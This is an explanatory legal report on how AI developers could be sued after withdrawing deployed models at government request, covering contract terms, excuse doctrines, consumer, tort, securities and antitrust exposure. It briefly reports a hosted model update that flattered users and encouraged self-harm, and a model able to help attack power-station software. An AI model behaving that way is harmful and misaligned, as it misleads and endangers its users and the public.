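# Liability shields for companies that comply with government emergency requests

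## What a withdrawal request is and what a legal shield does

A liability shield is a legal rule that protects a company from lawsuits over actions the government wanted it to take. Legislatures write these rules for emergencies, when officials need a private company to act quickly and the action will cost somebody money. In the United States, Congress has passed them for companies that share information about cyberattacks and for telephone companies that helped with surveillance. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, because a government may want a developer to withdraw a deployed model, which means making it unavailable to some or all of its users, temporarily or permanently.

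In a hypothetical case, an official at the US Department of Commerce telephones an AI developer at eight in the evening. Testers have found that a model the company released in the spring will help people attack the software that runs power stations, and the official asks the company to switch the model off that night. Several thousand businesses have built the model into their products. The official cites no statute and mentions no penalty. The company's engineers could switch the model off in minutes, but its lawyers first want to know whether customers could sue if the company agrees, and whether the official's request would help the company defend itself in court.

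### What a developer can switch off

If a company hosts its model, its engineers can restrict the model without shutting it down. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet, usually through an interface that lets their own software send it prompts. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do to such a model after release. The most drastic measure is to withdraw it from the market. The developer can instead block particular users, or block everyone except those on an approved list. It can also cap the number of prompts a customer may send in an hour, or remove a single capability, for instance by filtering out answers that look like malware.

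Each choice harms different customers. A malware filter doesn't affect a hospital-billing company, while an hourly cap may spare light users but ruin a business that runs the model all day. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, the developer caps prompts for everyone except customers it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services. In another, it decides against exempting approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts and continue the attack. A narrow measure would provoke the fewest lawsuits, but it can leave the danger in place.

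Sometimes a developer cannot limit a withdrawal to the users an order covers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). American customers lost a service that the order, on its face, let them keep. A legal defence based on the order would have to extend beyond the order's terms to cover that loss.

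Ordinary retirements of old models cause less trouble because customers know about them beforehand. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer over running models, found four vendors that had documented at least part of a procedure for throttling, suspending a customer, retiring a version or closing the platform. OpenAI, for example, emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to move, which an emergency withdrawal does not allow.

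None of these measures works on copies of a model whose weights the developer has published. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can take down the download page, which slows the spread, but existing copies keep working. A request to withdraw an open-weight model can therefore affect only future downloads and any version the developer hosts itself. Such a request should also produce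 fewer plaintiffs, since a business that runs its own copy has lost nothing.

### Requests, orders and unspoken threats

A company can refuse a government request without legal penalty, but the law requires it to obey an order and penalizes it if it does not. The evening telephone call is a request, and the June directive to Anthropic was an order. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identified the offices as the cyber director's and the science adviser's. OpenAI agreed, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was complying with a request, whereas Anthropic had obeyed a binding order.

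Officials have good reason to request withdrawals because they have little power to order them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal authority to halt machines, found that Congress has enacted no regime for stopping an AI system. A June 2026 executive order on frontier AI states that it does not authorise mandatory clearance of new models. The directive to Anthropic relied on existing export-control law, and according to Perez, OpenAI's delay rested on voluntary agreements.

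Many requests expose developers to almost no risk of lawsuits. GPT-5.6 was not yet on general sale, so no customer lost a service it was already using. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked several developers to pause research that might help to break encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The National Security Agency (NSA) has disputed reports of such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Pausing research would not take a service away from customers either. Developers are exposed when they switch off a model that businesses already use.

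Some requests carry an unspoken threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that the government first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or pull it, and issued the export-control order when the company refused. Any developer that receives a similar request now knows that story. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who see an informal licensing regime with no published criteria and no appeal.

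In free-speech cases, American courts have developed a test for when a government request becomes coercion. In the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook unrelated infractions if the insurance market Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Courts applying the test consider the official's authority, what the official communicated and how the recipient reacted. A government body can coerce without formal power to punish. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, the 1963 precedent behind *Vullo*, a state commission that blacklisted publications had no such power, but the Court still found that compliance with its notices "was not voluntary".

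In April 2026, a federal court in Illinois reached a similar view of officials who had pressed Apple and Facebook to remove tools for tracking immigration agents. The judge found that the officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals (Goldman, 2026, *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*).

These rulings would do little for the developer who gets the official's call. The plaintiffs were people whose speech the government wanted to suppress, and they sued the officials. The rulings don't give a company that gave in to pressure a defence against its own customers. The test also requires an effort to punish or suppress speech, and a request prompted by worry about power stations is not obviously such an effort.

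The word "order" matters to the company's lawyers because the standard contract defences include it but not "request". The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that the states have adopted, excuses a seller who fails to deliver because of good-faith compliance with a governmental "regulation or order". Under New York's version, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, the excuse holds even if the regulation or order later proves invalid. For contracts generally, including the service contracts under which most customers use a hosted model, lawyers look to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of judge-made law. Its equivalent rule, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith (2020), applies when a party cannot perform because of "having to comply" with a regulation or order.

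Oddly, a company may have an excuse for obeying an unlawful order but none for agreeing to a sensible, lawful request. A cautious lawyer could well advise the developer to ask the official for a binding written order that cites a statute. Getting one would take hours at best, and if no statute fits, the order may never come.

### What each kind of shield does to a lawsuit

Suppose the developer agrees anyway and the model stays off for three weeks. A customer that sells billing software to hospitals loses $10 million in refunds and cancelled sales, and it sues the developer for breach of contract. Suppose also that the contract neither excuses the developer nor caps its damages, and that without a shield the customer would win. The developer would pay its lawyers $1.5 million through a trial, or $200,000 if the court dismissed the case at the start.

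The weakest form of protection is statutory authorisation, a law that permits companies to withdraw a model when the government asks. It is a defence to any claim that the withdrawal was illegal, but the billing company's complaint is that the developer promised a service and stopped providing it. Permission to withdraw the model does not by itself release the developer from that promise, so the suit probably goes ahead unless the statute also overrides contracts.

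Immunity bars the suit itself. If the developer asks for dismissal and shows that the statute covers what it did, the court must end the case, ideally before either side has to hand over documents or produce witnesses. To do this quickly, the judge needs proof of the request that requires no further inquiry. Some laws provide for certification, in which a senior official states in writing that the government asked for the conduct. A telephone call produces no such statement. Secrecy makes proof harder still, because a company will struggle to prove a request that the government prefers not to acknowledge. VandeHei likened the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

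With an affirmative defence, the customer can sue and the developer then has to plead and prove that the statute protects it. If the statute protects only companies that acted in good faith, the billing company's lawyers can ask for every email the developer's executives sent that evening, and a real dispute about their motives may go to trial. The developer can still win, but it pays more to do so and cannot be sure of the outcome until the verdict.

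Preemption is the rule that a federal statute displaces conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, so under a broad enough statute the billing company could not sue for breach of contract. Claims under federal law, including most antitrust claims, would survive. But a clause aimed at state regulation of AI might not block claims over a promise the developer made voluntarily.

Indemnity leaves the right to sue intact, but the government promises to cover what the company loses in lawsuits. The billing company would still win and collect its money from the developer, and the Treasury would reimburse the developer. The official on the telephone could not simply offer this, because federal law generally forbids agencies from committing money that Congress has not appropriated.

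Retroactive immunity comes from a law that Congress passes after the conduct took place, as it did for the telephone companies in 2008. This immunity does not exist when the request arrives, so a developer that relies on it is betting that a future Congress will grant it.

The table below shows how the invented suit then ends, in millions of dollars, excluding the customer's own legal fees. The indemnity row assumes that the government's promise covers the developer's legal fees, and the last row assumes that Congress acts after the developer has spent $1 million on the case.

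| Shield | Customer bears | Developer bears | Government bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Statutory authorisation that does not override contracts | 0 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Immunity, with early dismissal | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Affirmative defence, proved at trial | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Preemption, with early dismissal | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Indemnity | 0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Retroactive immunity | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

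No shield eliminates the $10 million loss. Indemnity passes it to taxpayers, who benefited from the withdrawal. Immunity, preemption and a successful affirmative defence leave it with the billing company, which did nothing wrong and had no say. One argument for that outcome is that customers can prepare. Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, advised businesses after the June order to consider spreading their work across several models, and a customer that knows it cannot recover damages has a reason to take the advice. But Hengesbaugh conceded that this can be costly and inefficient, and a small firm may not be able to afford it.

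Developers can also protect themselves without a statute. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers use their customer contracts to reserve the right to restrict or withdraw a model. Such a clause binds the customers who sign it but doesn't protect the developer against claims from anyone else.

Legal risk is only one reason a developer might hesitate to comply. Switching off a model costs revenue and sends customers to competitors, and O'Brien and colleagues list financial and reputational damage alongside legal risk. The company may also think the official is wrong about the danger, as Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), even though it complied. A liability shield removes only the legal risk, so the case for a shield depends on whether fear of customer suits, contract damages or antitrust claims would otherwise slow compliance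 enough to matter in an emergency.

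## What customers, investors and injured people could sue for

A developer that withdraws a model at a government's request risks claims from its business customers, individual subscribers, shareholders, and people harmed while the service is off. Legion LegalTech went to court over an intervention of this kind in 2026. The amount a business customer could win depends first on its contract with the developer, and AI companies write their standard contracts to keep that amount small.

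### Suspension, refunds and caps in the standard contracts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on Claude, its family of models. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that its services face a risk or an attack, that the customer has broken its rules, or that the law prohibits it from providing the service. It may also do so if the service would become materially more expensive to provide, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. A government request is not on the list. The closest ground is a "risk to or attack on any of the Services", but a model that helps criminals break into power stations endangers the power stations, not Anthropic's services. Anthropic could argue that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, is itself an attack on the service. If that argument succeeded, Anthropic would owe the customer nothing,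 because it disclaims all liability for a suspension on any of the listed grounds.

The June order was an easier case because it made serving foreign nationals unlawful, so Anthropic could rely on the ground that the law prohibited the service. That ground applies less clearly to American customers, whom the order did not cover. The law firm Baker McKenzie attributed the wider shutdown to the potential consequences of noncompliance. An arbitrator would probably accept that Anthropic reasonably believed it could not serve Americans without also serving some foreign nationals.

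OpenAI has less room to suspend customers. Its May 2025 business agreement allows suspension if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or to stop a "Security Emergency", which covers only dangerous use by that customer or its users. A company that uses the service to send hospital bills isn't using it dangerously, so the clause would not justify cutting it off. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the 2025 agreement replaced, allowed suspension to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to any third party, and that wording would easily have covered the official's evening call. OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 1, 2026. Extracts from it in *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page by the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas, match the 2025 wording on refunds and excluded damages.

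Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), resells Claude and other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. Its customer agreement lets AWS terminate the agreement immediately "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". The same phrase appears in an older AWS agreement, on file with US securities regulators as AWS's *Exhibit 4.20*. The current agreement includes the phrase only in its termination terms, not in the separate clause on temporary suspension. If the government wanted one model turned off for a few weeks, AWS would have to end a customer's whole agreement, including its storage and databases, to rely on the phrase.

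The companies also treat changes to a service differently. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service does, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give thirty days' notice. AWS promises twelve months' warning before it discontinues an important function, except in an emergency or when it must comply with the law. Anthropic can end a business contract for any reason on thirty days' notice, which is far too slow for responding to an emergency request.

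Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises credits for downtime in these standard terms, but AWS does. Under its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, a customer gets back a percentage of the month's Bedrock charges in the affected region if availability falls below the promised level. For customers who reserve capacity, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) announced a target of 99.5 per cent, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a thirty-day month. A model that is off for 18 days of that month is available 40 per cent of the time, but the credit still could not exceed one month's bill. AWS also gives no credits for a period in which it has suspended the customer.

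All three companies limit a business customer's damages to twelve months of fees and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer switches off a model deliberately, so a customer's lawyer would call it wilful misconduct. This may be the customer's best way to avoid the cap, but the argument looks weak where the company acted on an official warning, because misconduct normally means something worse than a deliberate breach. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but section 1668 of California's Civil Code provides a narrow one by voiding terms that excuse a party's own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this section invalidates damage caps for wilful wrongs, though not for a plain breach of contract.

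Anthropic and OpenAI also require business customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. Their largest customers may have better terms. OpenAI's order forms override its standard agreement where the two conflict, and a bank spending tens of millions of dollars can bargain for uptime guarantees or a higher liability cap. Those contracts are private, so an estimate of the companies' exposure based on their public terms could miss the biggest claims.

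Individual subscribers get less. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may suspend or discontinue a service at any time without notice and accepts no liability for doing so. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide for advance notice and a refund of any unused prepaid fees if the company discontinues its services, but a subscriber who loses one model and keeps ChatGPT may not qualify.

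| Contract | Nearest ground for acting on a request | Refund or credit | Cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Risk to or attack on the services | None stated | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, business (2025) | Security emergency from the customer's own use | None unless the law requires it | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| AWS | Termination to comply with government requests | Uptime credits, but none during a suspension | 12 months' fees for the affected services |
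| Anthropic, US consumers | Any reason | None unless the law requires it | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, US consumers | Discontinuation, with advance notice | Prepaid, unused services | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more |

### When the law excuses a developer

A developer needs an excuse only if it has broken a promise. Anthropic's customers may struggle to identify a broken promise, because Anthropic offers its services "as available" and does not warrant that they will run without interruption. OpenAI's customers have a stronger basis for a claim, because OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The services do not match if the documentation lists a model that OpenAI has switched off.

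Even if a customer proves a breach, the company may have a defense. Both companies' contracts choose California law for American customers, and section 1511 of California's Civil Code excuses a party if the "operation of law" prevented or delayed its performance. An export-control order plainly qualifies, but a phone call from an official who cites no statute does not seem to.

Courts also draw on the rules about government orders in the Uniform Commercial Code and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Section 2-615 of the Code protects a seller even if the order later proves invalid, but the seller must tell its buyers promptly and, if it can still supply some of them, fairly share out what it has. A developer that kept the model running for favoured partners and cut off everyone else could lose this protection, unless the order itself made that distinction.

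Section 264 of the Restatement leads to a similar result. Under the general rule, a party escapes liability if an event made performance impracticable and both sides had assumed, when they signed, that it would not occur. Section 264 treats a government regulation or order as such an event, so the developer need not prove what the parties had assumed. The developer must still show that it could not both obey the order and perform the contract. According to the official commentary, it must also have tried, where appropriate, to keep the order from applying to it. Here too, the order need not be valid.

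Section 2-615 covers sales of goods, which the Code defines as movable things. Some courts have extended it to software that customers bought and installed, but access to a hosted model is closer to a service, since the customer never receives a copy. The section therefore applies to hosted models only by analogy, and a judge doesn't have to follow it. Section 264 isn't limited to goods, but a Restatement binds a court only to the extent that the state's judges have adopted it.

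A bare request fits neither rule well because nobody has to comply with it, but the developer could reasonably argue that the rules still apply. Under the commentary on both rules, courts should disregard technical distinctions between laws, regulations and orders, and the Restatement's commentary extends the rule to any governmental action. Since June 2026 a developer could also testify that it expected an order to follow if it refused. A judge might accept that such a threat amounts to an order in substance, but might equally ask why the company didn't wait for an actual order.

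Asking for an order is also risky, because under the commentary to section 2-615, a seller that colludes in bringing about the government's action loses the excuse. A developer arguably does that if it calls the official back and asks for a formal order to show its customers. Its lawyers would do better to ask which statute the official is relying on and let the department decide what to issue.

Contracts often replace these default rules with a force majeure clause, which excuses a party for events outside its control. OpenAI's clause lists "governmental action" as an example, while Anthropic's refers only to "circumstances beyond its reasonable control". Customers of either company would object that a developer that was free to refuse the request had the matter within its control. OpenAI has the better answer, because a call from the Commerce Department is governmental action in the ordinary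 sense of the words. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence supplies, gives companies a separate contract defence, but only for what they do under that Act.

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary on the June order by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that most agreements with AI providers permit suspension for regulatory compliance. That is a fair description of what happens when the government orders a suspension. If the government only requests one, the developer can make arguments under the contracts and the default rules, but none is certain to succeed. The developer depends more on the limits on damages.

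### What 18 days would cost

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 5,000 business customers, each paying a flat $1.2 million a year, and withdraws its model for 18 days. Refunding the lost days would cost $1.2 million × 18/365, or about $59,000, per customer and about $296 million in total. If each customer instead recovered the full twelve months of fees that the cap allows, the developer would owe $6 billion.

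The lower figure is much more realistic. A cap limits the damages a customer has proved and doesn't entitle anyone to the full amount. Customers that have given up the right to claim lost profits, lost revenue and other indirect losses have little left to prove except the price of the days they lost. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute. OpenAI doesn't explicitly exclude that cost, so a customer that paid a competitor 50% more for the 18 days might claim about $30,000 more.

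Even $296 million is probably too high. Many customers pay by use, so they have no fee to reclaim for the days when the model was off. Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running in June. A customer that could switch to one of them lost only the difference in value between the two models. Each customer must also bring its own arbitration, where legal fees could easily exceed $59,000. If one customer in ten pursued a full refund and won, the developer would pay about $30 million plus its own costs. That proportion is a guess, but most companies with a small claim against an important supplier will accept an apology and some free usage.

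The total would approach $6 billion only if arbitrators also set aside the exclusions. They could do so if they treated the shutdown as wilful misconduct under a contract like OpenAI's. The cap would not apply either in that case, and the total could exceed $6 billion. Under Anthropic's actual terms, the billing company in the earlier example would recover almost none of its $10 million.

### Subscribers and consumer law

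Consumer-protection statutes are harder for a company to contract around. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which bans various misleading sales practices, voids any waiver of the rights it grants. *Kahn v. Anthropic* (2026), a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco, relies on that act, on California's false advertising and unfair competition laws, and on negligent misrepresentation. Karl Kahn, a subscriber from Washington, D.C., alleges that Anthropic sold its "Max 5x" and "Max 20x" plans, at $100 and $200 a month, as offering five and twenty times the usage of its cheaper Pro plan. His lawyers compare usage figures from emails that Anthropic allegedly sent to subscribers in July 2025. According to those emails, most Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model, while most Max 20x users could expect 240 to 480 hours, six times as much.

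Kahn sued two days after the June order, but his case concerns usage limits, not the withdrawal. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max plans* reported that Anthropic declined to comment and that no court had certified a class at the time. The complaint is useful here mainly as a template, and it quotes a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that sends disputes to the courts of San Francisco. Anthropic's subscribers can therefore propose a class action, while its business customers have waived that right. OpenAI requires arbitration from consumers too, unless they opt out within thirty days of opening an account.

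A subscriber who lost access to a model would need a misleading statement to sue over, as Kahn has. A sales page offering a particular model was accurate when the company published it, and a later shutdown doesn't make it false. The claim would be much stronger if the developer kept using the model to sell plans after an official had asked the developer to withdraw it. Each subscriber could recover only a modest amount, since 18 days of a $200 monthly plan is worth $120. But a class of one million such subscribers would be claiming $120 million, with one set of lawyers and without a million separate arbitrations.

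Consumers in the European Union and the United Kingdom have rights that no contract can remove. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a subscriber whose service falls short of the contract can require the provider to fix it. If the provider doesn't, the subscriber can claim a proportionate price reduction or, if the defect is more than minor, cancel. A provider may change a service for a valid reason stated in the contract, but consumers may generally cancel free of charge if the change causes them more than minor harm. National law decides whether an obstacle beyond the provider's control excuses it, so whether an informal request from a foreign government would do so depends on the country.

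The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives broadly similar protection, and Anthropic has written contracts to match. Under an archived UK version of its *Consumer Terms of Service*, subscribers who leave after a material change get a partial refund. Anthropic also accepts liability for foreseeable loss, up to six months' payments or £100, whichever is more, and does not limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The developer could therefore owe refunds to UK subscribers after a withdrawal that left American subscribers with nothing.

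### People who come to harm while the service is off

Contract terms bind only the people who accept them. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag dangerous drug combinations, and a patient receives one on the night the developer switches the model off. The patient has no contract with the developer, so they are not bound by a liability cap or an arbitration clause. But they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, and American courts have been wary of imposing such duties on companies that supply an essential service to a whole city.

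The nearest precedent is *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), in which a tenant who fell on a dark staircase during New York's 1977 blackout sued the power company, Consolidated Edison. A jury in a separate case had already found the company grossly negligent in causing the blackout. New York's highest court still rejected the tenant's claim, because the landlord, not the tenant, was the customer for the stairway lighting. The judges feared that any other rule would let an unmanageable number of people sue the company.

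A patient's lawyers would answer that an AI developer knows which hospitals it serves and chose when to shut down. Other states do not have to follow New York, and a court elsewhere might agree that the developer should at least have given a warning. In that case the official's request would help the defence, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done in the circumstances, and an official warning about power stations is strong evidence that stopping was reasonable. The request gives the developer little help in a contract dispute, where the customer doesn't have to show that anyone behaved unreasonably.

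The developer's customers would have to pay for some of these claims. Under OpenAI's agreement, a business must cover third-party claims related to the applications it has built, so a maker of hospital software could have to pay for a patient's suit against OpenAI. AWS has a similar clause for claims about a customer's use of its services. Anthropic's clause is narrower. It covers claims about data the customer supplies and about uses that break Anthropic's rules, and it probably would not cover an injury from a shutdown.

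Businesses further down the chain that lose only money generally cannot recover it in a negligence suit. The economic loss rule usually limits recovery of lost income to plaintiffs who have also suffered physical injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), in which local businesses sued for income they lost after a leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months. The court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed them.

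An exception applies when the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a builder for finishing work on its premises late, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord. If a developer had built a custom version of a model for a firm through a reseller, the firm might try the same argument. The argument would fail for the billing company's ordinary customers.

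### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so investors could now also sue over a sudden withdrawal. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule, they would have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them, not just that the share price fell. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

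Confidential requests create a risk of investor lawsuits. Suppose an official asks a company on Monday to withdraw its best-selling model. On Tuesday an executive tells analysts that demand for the model is strong and that she sees no obstacle to growth, and on Thursday the company switches it off. Investors who bought shares on Wednesday would have a plausible case. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter for the company, because it lets investors who bought shares in a public offering sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive. AI companies already face securities claims over exaggerated descriptions of their technology. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) devotes a chapter to this practice, which it calls "AI washing".

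Shareholders who only think the board should have refused the request have a weaker claim. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, rarely second-guess directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects. To challenge how they struck that balance, shareholders in a listed company must hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

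### What changes if the developer refuses

A developer that refuses an emergency request avoids claims from its customers, but anyone later injured through the use of its model has a stronger case against it. Suppose the developer refuses, and two months later criminals use its model to shut down a power station. A man who depends on a home ventilator dies in the blackout, and his family sues the developer for negligence.

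The family can use the telephone call to show that an official described the danger to the company in advance, rather than having to prove that the company should have foreseen such an attack. Rules of evidence often exclude a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true. The family can instead offer the call to prove that the company received a warning, which doesn't depend on whether the official was right.

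The warning also weakens what would ordinarily be the developer's best defence, that criminals caused the death. Under a widely followed rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime does not relieve a careless party of responsibility if the likelihood of that crime made its conduct careless. The official had warned the company about attacks on power stations, and the death resulted from such an attack.

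American law is less clear on whether a company must recall a dangerous product on request. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability, a company is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the company starts one voluntarily and does it badly. On that view, ignoring a request breaches no duty. California's standard jury instructions, however, let jurors hold a manufacturer liable if a reasonable one would have recalled the product. Courts also have not settled whether AI software counts as a product, although in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. The recall question may matter less for a hosted model, because a developer that keeps the model running after a warning is still supplying it and knows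 of the warning, whereas a carmaker that declines to recall a car has already sold it.

The warning also affects how much a jury may award. California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, for "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A record of an executive declining an official's request can support such an award. No twelve-month cap applies, because the family has signed nothing.

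A new EU directive will soon increase the risk in Europe. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under it, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. A victim's lawyers would argue that a request to withdraw a model is such an intervention.

A refusal does not prove negligence, because officials can be wrong. A developer that tested the alleged flaw, recorded the results and found them harmless has a good argument to put to a jury. The argument is stronger if rival models could do the same thing, because switching off its own model would then have prevented nothing. Anthropic took roughly this position in June, when it said that the capability in question was widely available elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's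 launch materials, which had acknowledged that models of this class could help malicious actors. A victim's lawyers would contrast the two statements, but they would face difficulties too, mainly in proving which model the attackers had used. The economic loss rule would exclude every business that lost only trade in the blackout, and if the request was classified, the family might never learn of it.

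Shareholders could also sue after a refusal, and their claim would be stronger than after a withdrawal. Delaware law holds directors liable if they consciously ignore warnings about a risk central to the business. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, shareholders alleged that the board had neglected aircraft safety and failed to respond properly to the first crash. A Delaware judge let the case go forward in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. A board that heard about an official's warning and never discussed it would be in a similar position.

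A developer that complies gets some protection that it would not get by refusing. If it withdraws the model after someone has been hurt, federal evidence rules prevent the victim from using the withdrawal to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. Several federal appeals courts have held that this protection does not cover steps a government forced on the company. So on this point, unusually, a developer does better by agreeing to a request than by waiting for an order.

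Negligence law therefore already gives a developer that believes the danger is real a reason to agree to the shutdown. Customers' claims over the shutdown are likely to be small and capped, while claims over deaths have no contractual limit. But a developer that thinks the official is mistaken expects no victims, so the certain cost of refunds and lost sales may lead it to refuse.

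## Antitrust risk when several companies withdraw models together

A developer that sees no point in withdrawing its model while rival models stay on sale may do so if its rivals withdraw theirs too. Officials should also want a joint withdrawal, since an attacker who loses access to one company's model can open an account with another. But competitors that agree on what to withdraw, and for how long, risk antitrust suits, in which courts triple the damages and may disregard the liability caps in the developers' contracts.

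### What section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against cartels, bans any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has long read it to ban only unreasonable restraints. A customer who sues for damages must prove that separate companies reached an agreement, that the agreement restrained competition unreasonably, and that the customer lost money because of it.

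An antitrust suit against a single developer that obeyed a single request will usually fail because the developer agreed only with a government official, not with a competitor. A developer that obeys an order is even safer. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a rent ceiling imposed by a city was not an agreement among the landlords who had to obey it.

The withdrawal of three developers' models on the same night is also weak evidence that the developers agreed to act together. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. If an official gave three developers the same warning about power stations, the warning explains why each of them acted.

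Plaintiffs can prove an agreement without a signed document. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. He demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films the chain had shown and stop showing those films in double bills. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them, although nobody testified to one. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

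Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court judges it in one of two ways. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without considering their effects or the companies' motives. Price-fixing is the standard example, and a bare agreement between rivals to sell less is another. The court judges most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants then try to justify the agreement by showing that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same benefit.

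An agreement to take models off sale looks like an agreement to sell less. The developers would reply that judges reserve the per se rule for arrangements they know well, and no American court appears to have ruled on a joint withdrawal of AI models. If officials had proposed the withdrawal and it was short and narrow, a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

Even then, safety is an awkward justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for buyers, and a court may not decide otherwise for one industry. The people who gain most from a joint withdrawal depend on the power stations, but most of them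 don't buy AI models, so their safety isn't obviously a benefit to competition.

Developers have a better argument if they can present the withdrawal as a product-safety standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its model code, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a plastic conduit manufacturer. But the Court also accepted that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and follow procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result. A developer could argue that customers want a model that criminals can't turn against them, and that an outside laboratory, not a rival, decided which models had failed, although it would be hard to put that argument together in one evening.

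### Treble damages and class actions

A successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times its loss, plus its lawyers' fees. Every participant in the agreement is liable for the whole sum, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) a company that pays cannot make the others contribute.

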